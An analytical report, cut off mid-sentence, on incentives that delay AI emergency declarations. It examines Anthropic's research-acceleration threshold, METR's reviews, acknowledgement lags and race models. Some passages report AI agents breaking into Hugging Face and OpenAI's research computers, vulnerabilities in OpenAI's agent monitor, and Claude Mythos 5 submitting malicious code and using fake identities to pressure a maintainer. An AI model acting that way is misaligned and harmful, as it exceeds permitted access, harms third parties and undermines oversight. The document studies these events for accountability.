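# Incentives against declaring an AI emergency under commercial and geopolitical competition

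## What counts as declaring an AI emergency, and who can do it?

A declaration of an AI emergency is a formal acknowledgement by a company or government that AI has become dangerous, made in a form that triggers duties, powers or a meeting of decision-makers. A warning, which anyone can give, is a public statement that a danger exists, and does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Very few people can make a declaration, and they tend to be the ones who would lose from it. A company that announces it has built something dangerous may lose customers to a rival, or face lawsuits and a falling share price. A government may have secrets to protect, or may have promised voters that AI will make them richer.

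The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They might have to declare a capability jump, a rise in what an AI system can do that is large and fast enough to outpace existing safeguards. For example, a single round of training might take a model from finding an occasional software bug to breaking into hospital networks unaided, while hospitals still install security fixes once a quarter. Forecasts offer little protection against such jumps. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude and that new capabilities can emerge abruptly. It argues that governments should prepare for many scenarios instead of planning only for the most likely one.

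The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They think this holds even if computing power stops growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Progress could be even faster if AI also improves AI.

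Developers compete for customers, staff and investment, and each has reason to fear falling behind if it slows down alone. States also compete. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) set the goal of leading in frontier AI and securing America's "continued technological dominance".

Developers test their models before outsiders can use them, so they normally learn of a jump in capability first. A few officials may learn of it next. Under a 2026 executive order, developers voluntarily share certain new models with the federal government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Everyone else depends on what the developers and officials choose to disclose.

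### A speech and a proclamation

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency and called for "immediate and bold action" from Congress. His office titled the text "Sanders Declares a National Emergency on AI", according to a copy at Targeted News Service. Sanders relied heavily on other people's warnings, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta's Alexandr Wang and more than 1,000 scientists (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

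Bernie Sanders's speech had no legal force as an emergency declaration, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported that the speech changed no law and that no vote followed it. Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI with intellectual abilities beyond those of humans) had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, so the speech may still matter politically.

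That rule comes from the US Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976). The president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the provisions of law under which officials will act before any emergency powers can be used. Each house of Congress must then meet at least every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The president can also end it, and it lapses after a year unless the president gives notice of renewal in the 90 days before the anniversary. Courts can review how a president uses the powers, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* lists public opinion among the restraints.

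To get any use out of a declaration, a president therefore has to pick a remedy and keep defending it, not just agree that the situation is alarming. Candidates include the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and export controls, which LawAI, an organization that studies the law around AI, lists among the more promising existing authorities for dealing with frontier AI.

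The United States already has a national emergency in a related field. President Biden declared it in August 2023, in the executive order that the Federal Register published as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026) records its renewal on 3 August 2026. That emergency is about losing the race to "countries of concern" as they advance in sensitive technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses. A president who wanted to act on a dangerous jump in AI capabilities inside an American company would presumably have to declare a separate emergency.

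### The rungs in between

Some less dramatic forms of acknowledgement fall between a senator's speech and a president's proclamation, and these are probably the ones to watch if AI capabilities jump.

A developer can announce that it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in November 2026 for its threshold on AI speeding up AI research. Such policies rest on if-then commitments, in which a company agrees to take stated security or safety measures if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability. Nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive, but the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result itself. Mengesha and colleagues observe that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a developer has crossed one. They add that without verification and enforcement,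 commercial pressure to keep pace with rivals tends to outweigh voluntary restraint.

Outsiders can say that a company has crossed a line, but they can only warn. Common Dreams reported that Sanders, in an earlier appeal to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, argued that AI capabilities had already "reached a critical threshold" and that the companies' own commitments therefore required them to pause. If the companies disagree about where the threshold lies, no independent arbiter can settle the dispute.

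Governments may come to rely on these company findings. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which deals with China's emergency planning, suggests that developers' capability tests and thresholds could form part of the first two phases of a state's emergency response. A company's finding would then carry much more weight, and the company would have more consequences to consider before making it.

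A developer may also have to report an incident to a regulator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires reports of critical safety incidents. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, and a jump in capability may not have caused any.

A higher level of declaration is a call to convene decision-makers. The most detailed version is a sketch by MacAskill that Forethought published in January 2026. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical and economic benchmarks, would judge whether the intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month if the panel judged that it had, and to holding a convention on how to govern what comes next. Other countries that verifiably paused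 could send delegates. MacAskill wants the trigger early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country has far more power than all the others, yet late enough that ordinary politicians can see the explosion coming. One argument for the plan is that politicians find it easier to respond to an event on a specific date than to a gradual process.

One objection is that the leading country gains most by continuing, so it has little reason to pause. MacAskill replies that a pause lowers the risk that rivals steal the models, cut off supplies or attack first, and that current leaders have their own reasons to be uneasy about an explosion. This argument works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead, as MacAskill more or less concedes. A reader commenting on the proposal raises two other concerns: the panel might declare an explosion because AI had met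 some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding, or everyone might wait for a singularity that never arrives while smaller dangers accumulate. Still, the scheme has an advantage over company thresholds, because the people who judge whether the threshold has been passed are not the people selling the model.

Emergency powers have to be set up before a crisis. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, recommends that governments create crisis decision-making powers with trigger conditions defined in advance and subject to democratic accountability. Crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones, and the institute writes that responses "fragment or stall" where people contest the authority of those in charge.

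### Why a declarer waits longer than society would want

A private actor can declare an emergency too late even when everyone involved is honest and agrees on the evidence. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

A developer suspects that its new model is dangerous. Declaring costs the developer 5, whether or not the danger is real: the customers leave either way. If the danger is real, early action is worth 100 to society as a whole, and of that 100 the developer itself gets 10. The rest goes to people who will never pay the developer for it. Declaring is worthwhile when the probability of real danger, *p*, times the benefit exceeds the cost:

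*p* × benefit > cost, so *p* > cost ÷ benefit

The developer should declare once *p* passes 5% (5 ÷ 100) if all the benefits are counted, but it will wait until *p* passes 50% (5 ÷ 10) if it counts only its own. An actor's declaration point is the probability of real danger at which it would choose to declare.

Suppose each month's evidence doubles the odds that the danger is real. A starting probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. After one month the odds are 2 to 19, or about 10%. The probability then rises to 17%, 30% and 46% over the next three months, and passes 50% early in the fifth. The delay is a little over four months, even though no one has lied or misread a test.

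MacAskill's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would build over "a number of months or a small number of years". If it took only months, the developer's four-month wait would use up a good part of the available time.

The results are sensitive to the assumed numbers. If the developer loses 9 by declaring instead of 5, it waits until it is 90% sure. If it loses 10 or more, declaring is never worthwhile, however sure it is. If the loss stays at 5 but the developer's share of the benefit doubles to 20, it declares at 25% and the delay falls to under three months. If the government is so badly prepared that early action achieves only half as much, the developer's share falls to 5, which equals its loss, so it gains nothing by declaring even when it is certain. Poor preparation therefore weakens the response to an emergency and also makes a declaration less likely.

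That last case is plausible. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities and judged that some scenarios in which humans lose control of AI would require as many as 12 of them, with no substitutes, so the response would fail if any one were missing. They treat the results as tentative. The exercise covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each.

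### Honest waiting and motivated delay

The example is unfair to the developer in one respect, because it leaves out the harm a false alarm does to everyone else. Someone who always declared at exactly 5% would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Hospitals would switch off useful software, governments would spend money and attention, and by the third or fourth alarm few people would be listening. If the harm to others is set at 20 whenever the danger turns out to be unreal, the right declaration point for society rises from 5% to about 21%. Half of the developer's apparent delay was therefore reasonable caution, which leaves a delay of roughly two months.

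Waiting for more evidence can also be useful, because another month of testing may show that there is no emergency or that the danger is of a different kind. Britain's risk register, for example, ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not account for the asymptomatic spread of COVID-19. An impartial judge would decide whether to wait by weighing how much more testing could reveal against how quickly the chance to act is closing.

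Motivated delay means waiting because acknowledging an emergency would harm the interests of whoever must acknowledge it, rather than because the evidence is unclear. The two kinds of waiting look much alike from outside, since a company with a bad motive will also say it needs more data. Three signs help to tell them apart, though none is proof.

If a company's staff have concluded that a model is dangerous and have begun to act on that conclusion, but the company still describes the question as open in its published reports, then unclear evidence cannot fully explain why it has not declared an emergency. A gap of a few days between the private and public assessments may only mean that someone is checking the figures, but a gap of months is harder to excuse, especially if the company has raised money or launched a product in the meantime.

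Withheld evidence is another sign. Often it is redacted, meaning that the company or government that supplied it asked for it to be removed from the published report. This can be reasonable, because details of a dangerous capability may help an attacker or a competitor. The deciding factor is whether an independent reviewer saw the full material and could say publicly how the missing parts affect the conclusion.

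The third is a threshold that changes as a developer's models approach it. Early thresholds were guesses, and developers should revise them as they learn more. But honest revisions should sometimes make a threshold stricter, and the reasons given should be ones that would have been just as good before the latest test results arrived. When a company loosens a definition shortly before its next model would have met it, people will naturally suspect that it did so to avoid crossing the threshold, and the burden is on the company to show otherwise.

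## How promptly did developers acknowledge the capability jumps of 2026?

Outsiders can usually tell when a company acknowledged a capability jump, but not when it learned of the jump. For Anthropic in 2026 they have some evidence of both, because the company let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent nonprofit that tests frontier models, compare the public and private versions of one of its risk assessments. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models.

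Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a research acceleration threshold, the level of AI-driven speed-up in AI research at which the company takes on new duties. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, summarizes the test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Because expected progress counts and a plausible cause is enough, the company can reach the threshold before it is sure of either the speed-up or its cause.

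### The August report

On 14 August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models. It covered the period up to 15 July, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and that it thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by describing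 the speed-up as about 2 instead of below 2.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of research speed. The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off. The remark that would have corrected that impression appeared only in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because the threshold concerns how fast models are improving, and a fast-improving model may still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration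 that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR (2026) had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the published evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

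Anthropic reworded the threshold between the two reports and listed the change in the August report. Its list of policy versions shows four revisions after version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. The last, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, one week before the August report's cut-off date. A company trying to avoid its threshold would be unlikely to choose a test that counts expected progress, although rewording a threshold when close to it invites suspicion. The baseline leaves more room for discretion, because someone has to decide when AI began to contribute much to research. If progress was already speeding up, a later date gives a faster baseline and a smaller multiple.

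### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

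The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it was about as plausible that the pace had more than doubled as that it had not.

Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its past progress, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong fitted the data quite well with a single jump in the spring of 2026 followed by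 growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure reveals an ambiguity in how people discuss the threshold. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would fit Anthropic's public claim in August, which compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Cotra's summary of the threshold instead compares the total pace with the past pace, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

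METR had important limits on what it could see. It neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

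### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

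That reason is believable, because every rival could use a list of what limits progress at a leading developer and what no longer does. The pattern of redactions in 2026 also fits it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with a few noted exceptions the companies redacted nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing. If the company had mainly wanted to hide embarrassing material, it would probably have cut the discussion of misaligned models too, but what it cut was material that competitors could use.

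The evidence that would help a rival most is also the best evidence on whether Anthropic had passed its threshold. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, though it could say how much its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and Anthropic let it state those conclusions freely. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions, which gives it a reason not to complain.

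The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

### Eight days in November

Anthropic's public position changed quickly once METR's work was finished. On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reported that this disclosure was new and that Anthropic was still assessing its data. The company also said it had no plans to let its Claude models design and build their successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It told TechCrunch the same day that its current models had not crossed the threshold (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*).

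METR published its two reports on 5 November. Four days later, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical document released with the model), Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say that it had now met the threshold. It explained that this judgment came from its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not from the performance of its existing ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model while the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

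The formal acknowledgement came 118 days after the August report's cut-off date and 88 days after its publication. If Anthropic was advancing at twice the old pace, it made as much progress in those 118 days as it previously would have in nearly eight months.

METR's report may have prompted the declaration, but the order of events does not prove it. Three days before METR published, Anthropic said the threshold was near. But Anthropic had probably seen the findings by then, because it had the right to redact METR's text.

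### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

On 6 November, four days before Anthropic's determination, Cotra wrote that, on her reading of METR's report and the policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She argued that progress had been about twice as fast for a year, and that AI was probably most of the reason it was still that fast.

Cotra also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to produce such a result. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally, so labor has to rise by the square of the desired speedup. Allowing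 for uncertainty in the first step, she gets a range of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to around 10, very tentatively, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

In April, Anthropic had used a much less generous conversion from staff productivity to overall progress. Its survey of technical staff found that Claude Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, and that reaching 2 would take roughly a 40-fold productivity uplift. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, reports these figures and cautions that the survey was an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization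 Redwood Research, estimated that a 4-fold uplift would already speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the conversion:

overall speed-up = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *L*^*a*

In the formula, *s* is the share of ordinary progress that comes from better algorithms, *L* is the factor by which researchers' effective labor increases, and *a* measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to labor. Cotra's figures imply that *s* is between a half and two-thirds, and that *a* is a half. With *L* at 12, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.2 to 2.6, without allowing for discoveries getting harder. Anthropic estimated in April that *L* must be about 40 to double the pace of progress, which implies that *a* is only 0.25 to 0.3 for the same values of *s*. With *L* at 12, the speed-up is then just under 1.6.

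The same survey answer therefore puts Anthropic comfortably past its threshold or well short of it, depending on a number that Anthropic chooses itself and nobody has measured well. Redwood Research had seen this difficulty in April, when it asked Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* to state more precisely how much faster the company and its key staff thought their research was going, even if Anthropic had to redact some of the reasons.

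### In Anthropic's defense

People with no stake in Anthropic's sales shared the company's uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If independent specialists were surprised in November, Anthropic's caution in August can be explained without assuming bad faith.

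Anthropic had also discussed the trend publicly. In June, its *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a system card about six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 times in another. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included recent internal models that the public could not use.

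Anthropic also gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data". An outsider can criticize the wording of the August report in such detail only because Anthropic showed METR the private version. The company volunteered other awkward facts in August. It revealed an unreleased system, Model 2, more capable than its best public one, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and admitted that it had run contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters for eleven months. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to.

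The weakest part of the defense is Anthropic's own claim in November that it had met the threshold only on the basis of expected progress. The policy in force since July already counted expected progress. By August Anthropic had a central estimate just below 2, thought it might already have passed 2, and had a stronger model waiting. It would seem to have had grounds to expect a doubling fairly soon. But it also believed the estimate was probably too high, which counts against this, and its forecasts, which it redacted, may have changed in the autumn.

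The reporting schedule adds a delay, even if no one intends it. Anthropic planned in February to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August report was already a month out of date when it appeared. If a model crosses the capability threshold soon after a report's cut-off date, the company could take half a year to acknowledge it, unless it makes a separate announcement as it did in November.

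### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was much quicker to acknowledge the big capability jump that spring. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, one to five weeks after the outside testing. Staff had presumably used it for some time before that.

Anthropic reported that Mythos scored about 8 points higher on the capabilities index than the top model of two months earlier, a gain that used to take roughly six months. It calculated that its rate of improvement had increased by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point, and said it did not know whether the trend would continue. The company withheld the model from the general public because of its hacking abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about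 seven months ahead of trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

Anthropic attributed the advance to human researchers working without significant help from AI. This claim mattered for the threshold because an advance made by humans would not count as AI speeding up research. Anthropic called it the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", and withheld the details because they could help other developers, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

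### Incidents at OpenAI and in a British test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the following month, so the public had an outside account within two months. Such an incident is harder to keep quiet than a fast-improving benchmark score, because the victim is another company with its own security staff and no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation.

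The lag was longer for a breach that stayed inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained unauthorized access to the company's research computers. OpenAI had published a brief report about it by around 11 November, almost four months later, when dprkay linked to it on LessWrong.

Measuring the lag from the event can exaggerate how long a company knew about it, because staff may discover an incident late. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use. A company with weak monitoring may be slow to acknowledge problems because it has not noticed them, but it also decides how much to spend on monitoring, so late discovery is only a partial excuse.

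In the British case, a government body was the first to know. During a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October, two to four months after the test, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same month. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, so a law that requires reports only after confirmed harm might never have made the episode public.

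The institute used some of the time to replay the scenario, and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. That finding is more informative than a bare announcement in July would have been. A short notice followed by a full report would have given the public both, at the risk of some alarming headlines before anyone could explain the behavior.

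### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

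Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The statements do not strictly contradict each other. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if the remaining problems are getting harder. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The statements alone do not show whether Google DeepMind is accelerating.

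### How long each acknowledgement took

| Case | Event or early evidence | Public acknowledgement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's evaluation, March | 7 April | 1 to 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's research acceleration threshold | Models of 15 July, which had plausibly crossed it | 10 November | 17 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | July | August at the latest | 2 months at most |
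| Breach of OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | By about 11 November | Up to 16 weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | July | October | 2 to 4 months |
| Google DeepMind's acceleration | October report of no significant speed-up | Kavukcuoglu's interview, 29 November | 1 to 2 months between the two accounts |

Motivated delay is most likely in the case of Anthropic's threshold. For almost three months, while it prepared to sell shares, the company's private view was more worrying than its public one. But its staff had concluded only that a doubling was plausible, and did not know that they had passed the threshold. The company withheld most of the key evidence, though METR saw it and could report how far its conclusions depended on it. The threshold's wording changed just before the cut-off date but was not obviously loosened. Overall, it seems more likely that the company understated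 an uncomfortable estimate than that it hid a settled conclusion.

Mythos Preview was announced a few weeks after testing, which is about as long as careful checking would take. Anthropic shared the withheld details with reviewers and kept the factor of 2 in its threshold. The doubtful step is the conversion from staff productivity to overall progress. It kept the estimate below 2, and Greenblatt's figures contradict it.

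OpenAI's prompt disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in shows little sign of motivated delay, though the company may have had no choice but to disclose it. The breach of OpenAI's own computers is more troubling because nearly four months is a long time to produce a brief report. The date on which staff discovered the breach would show how long the company knew about it before telling the public. Neither incident involved a capability threshold, nor did the British test. The institute's experiments account for at least part of the wait in the British case.

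Google DeepMind's published finding was misleading if its researchers already believed in October that AI was a major cause of their gains. An evaluator with the access METR had at Anthropic could check this by comparing the October index with the scores of models that were unreleased at the time.

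## What does a developer lose to its rivals by declaring?

A developer that declares a capability jump may have to restrict a product, move staff to safety work or postpone training its next model, while its rivals can carry on as before. Everyone becomes a little safer, but only the declarer bears the loss, and the size of that loss depends on how much a few months' lead is worth. Several economists have tried to work this out with models of the AI race.

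### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. One company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Being ahead improves a company's odds, but a company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other still wins only 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

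Slower progress is usually safer in this model because it leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. The common rule in the table sets one research share for all the companies, chosen to maximize their combined value.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
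|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if

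*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *V* is the danger that the month removes, *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much arriving early helps to win the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's figures, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the month is worth taking whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25%. A month that removed 2% would therefore benefit the industry as a whole, even though any company that took it alone would lose.

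Part of the gap arises because each company counts its own losses from a catastrophe and ignores the equal losses to the other two. This raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%. Competition for leadership adds the other 7.5 percentage points.

The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is harder to pin down because the contest and the harm companies ignore multiply each other's effects, so the share depends on which is removed first. If speed no longer helped to win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If the companies first began to count the harm they do to each other, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk and ignored harm for 35%. When Gan assumes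 a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, making ignored harm the larger factor.

These figures are illustrative, not predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. No strength of contest produces that result if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of only 5 to 10%. The model also leaves out revenue during the race, although a company that did less research could sell the spare computing power to customers.

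### The price of four months

Gan's formulas can also be used to estimate what one company loses by delaying. If it halves its research and finishes four months late while its rivals change nothing, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 27%, and its expected worth if everyone survives falls by about 11%. But the chance that everyone survives rises from 25% to almost 28%, so overall the company is only about 1% worse off.

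That result is partly built in, since Gan fitted the contest to make 50% each company's best choice, and small moves away from a company's best choice reduce its payoff only slightly. Still, it shows that when the evidence is unclear, competition puts the most pressure on those who are least worried. A company convinced of the danger would consider four months a small sacrifice, whereas one that thought the danger negligible would see only the 11% loss.

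If one company alone nearly stopped, cutting its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its chance of winning the prize would fall to about 1%, and it would be roughly a fifth worse off even after allowing for the better odds of survival. Its rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it applied to everyone.

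### How hidden progress undermines an agreement

Developers could avoid much of this loss by pacing, which means deliberately slowing improvements in AI capabilities, usually by agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to such an agreement. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's models are ahead of safety. Under the agreement, both firms develop at the same speed as safety.

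Now suppose that new models stay inside a firm for some time before release, and that rivals can see only released models. Let this lag, *L*, be six months, and let safety advance at half of full speed. One firm secretly breaks the agreement and goes to full speed. For six months its rival sees only models built at the agreed pace, so it has no reason to react. Meanwhile the cheat gains

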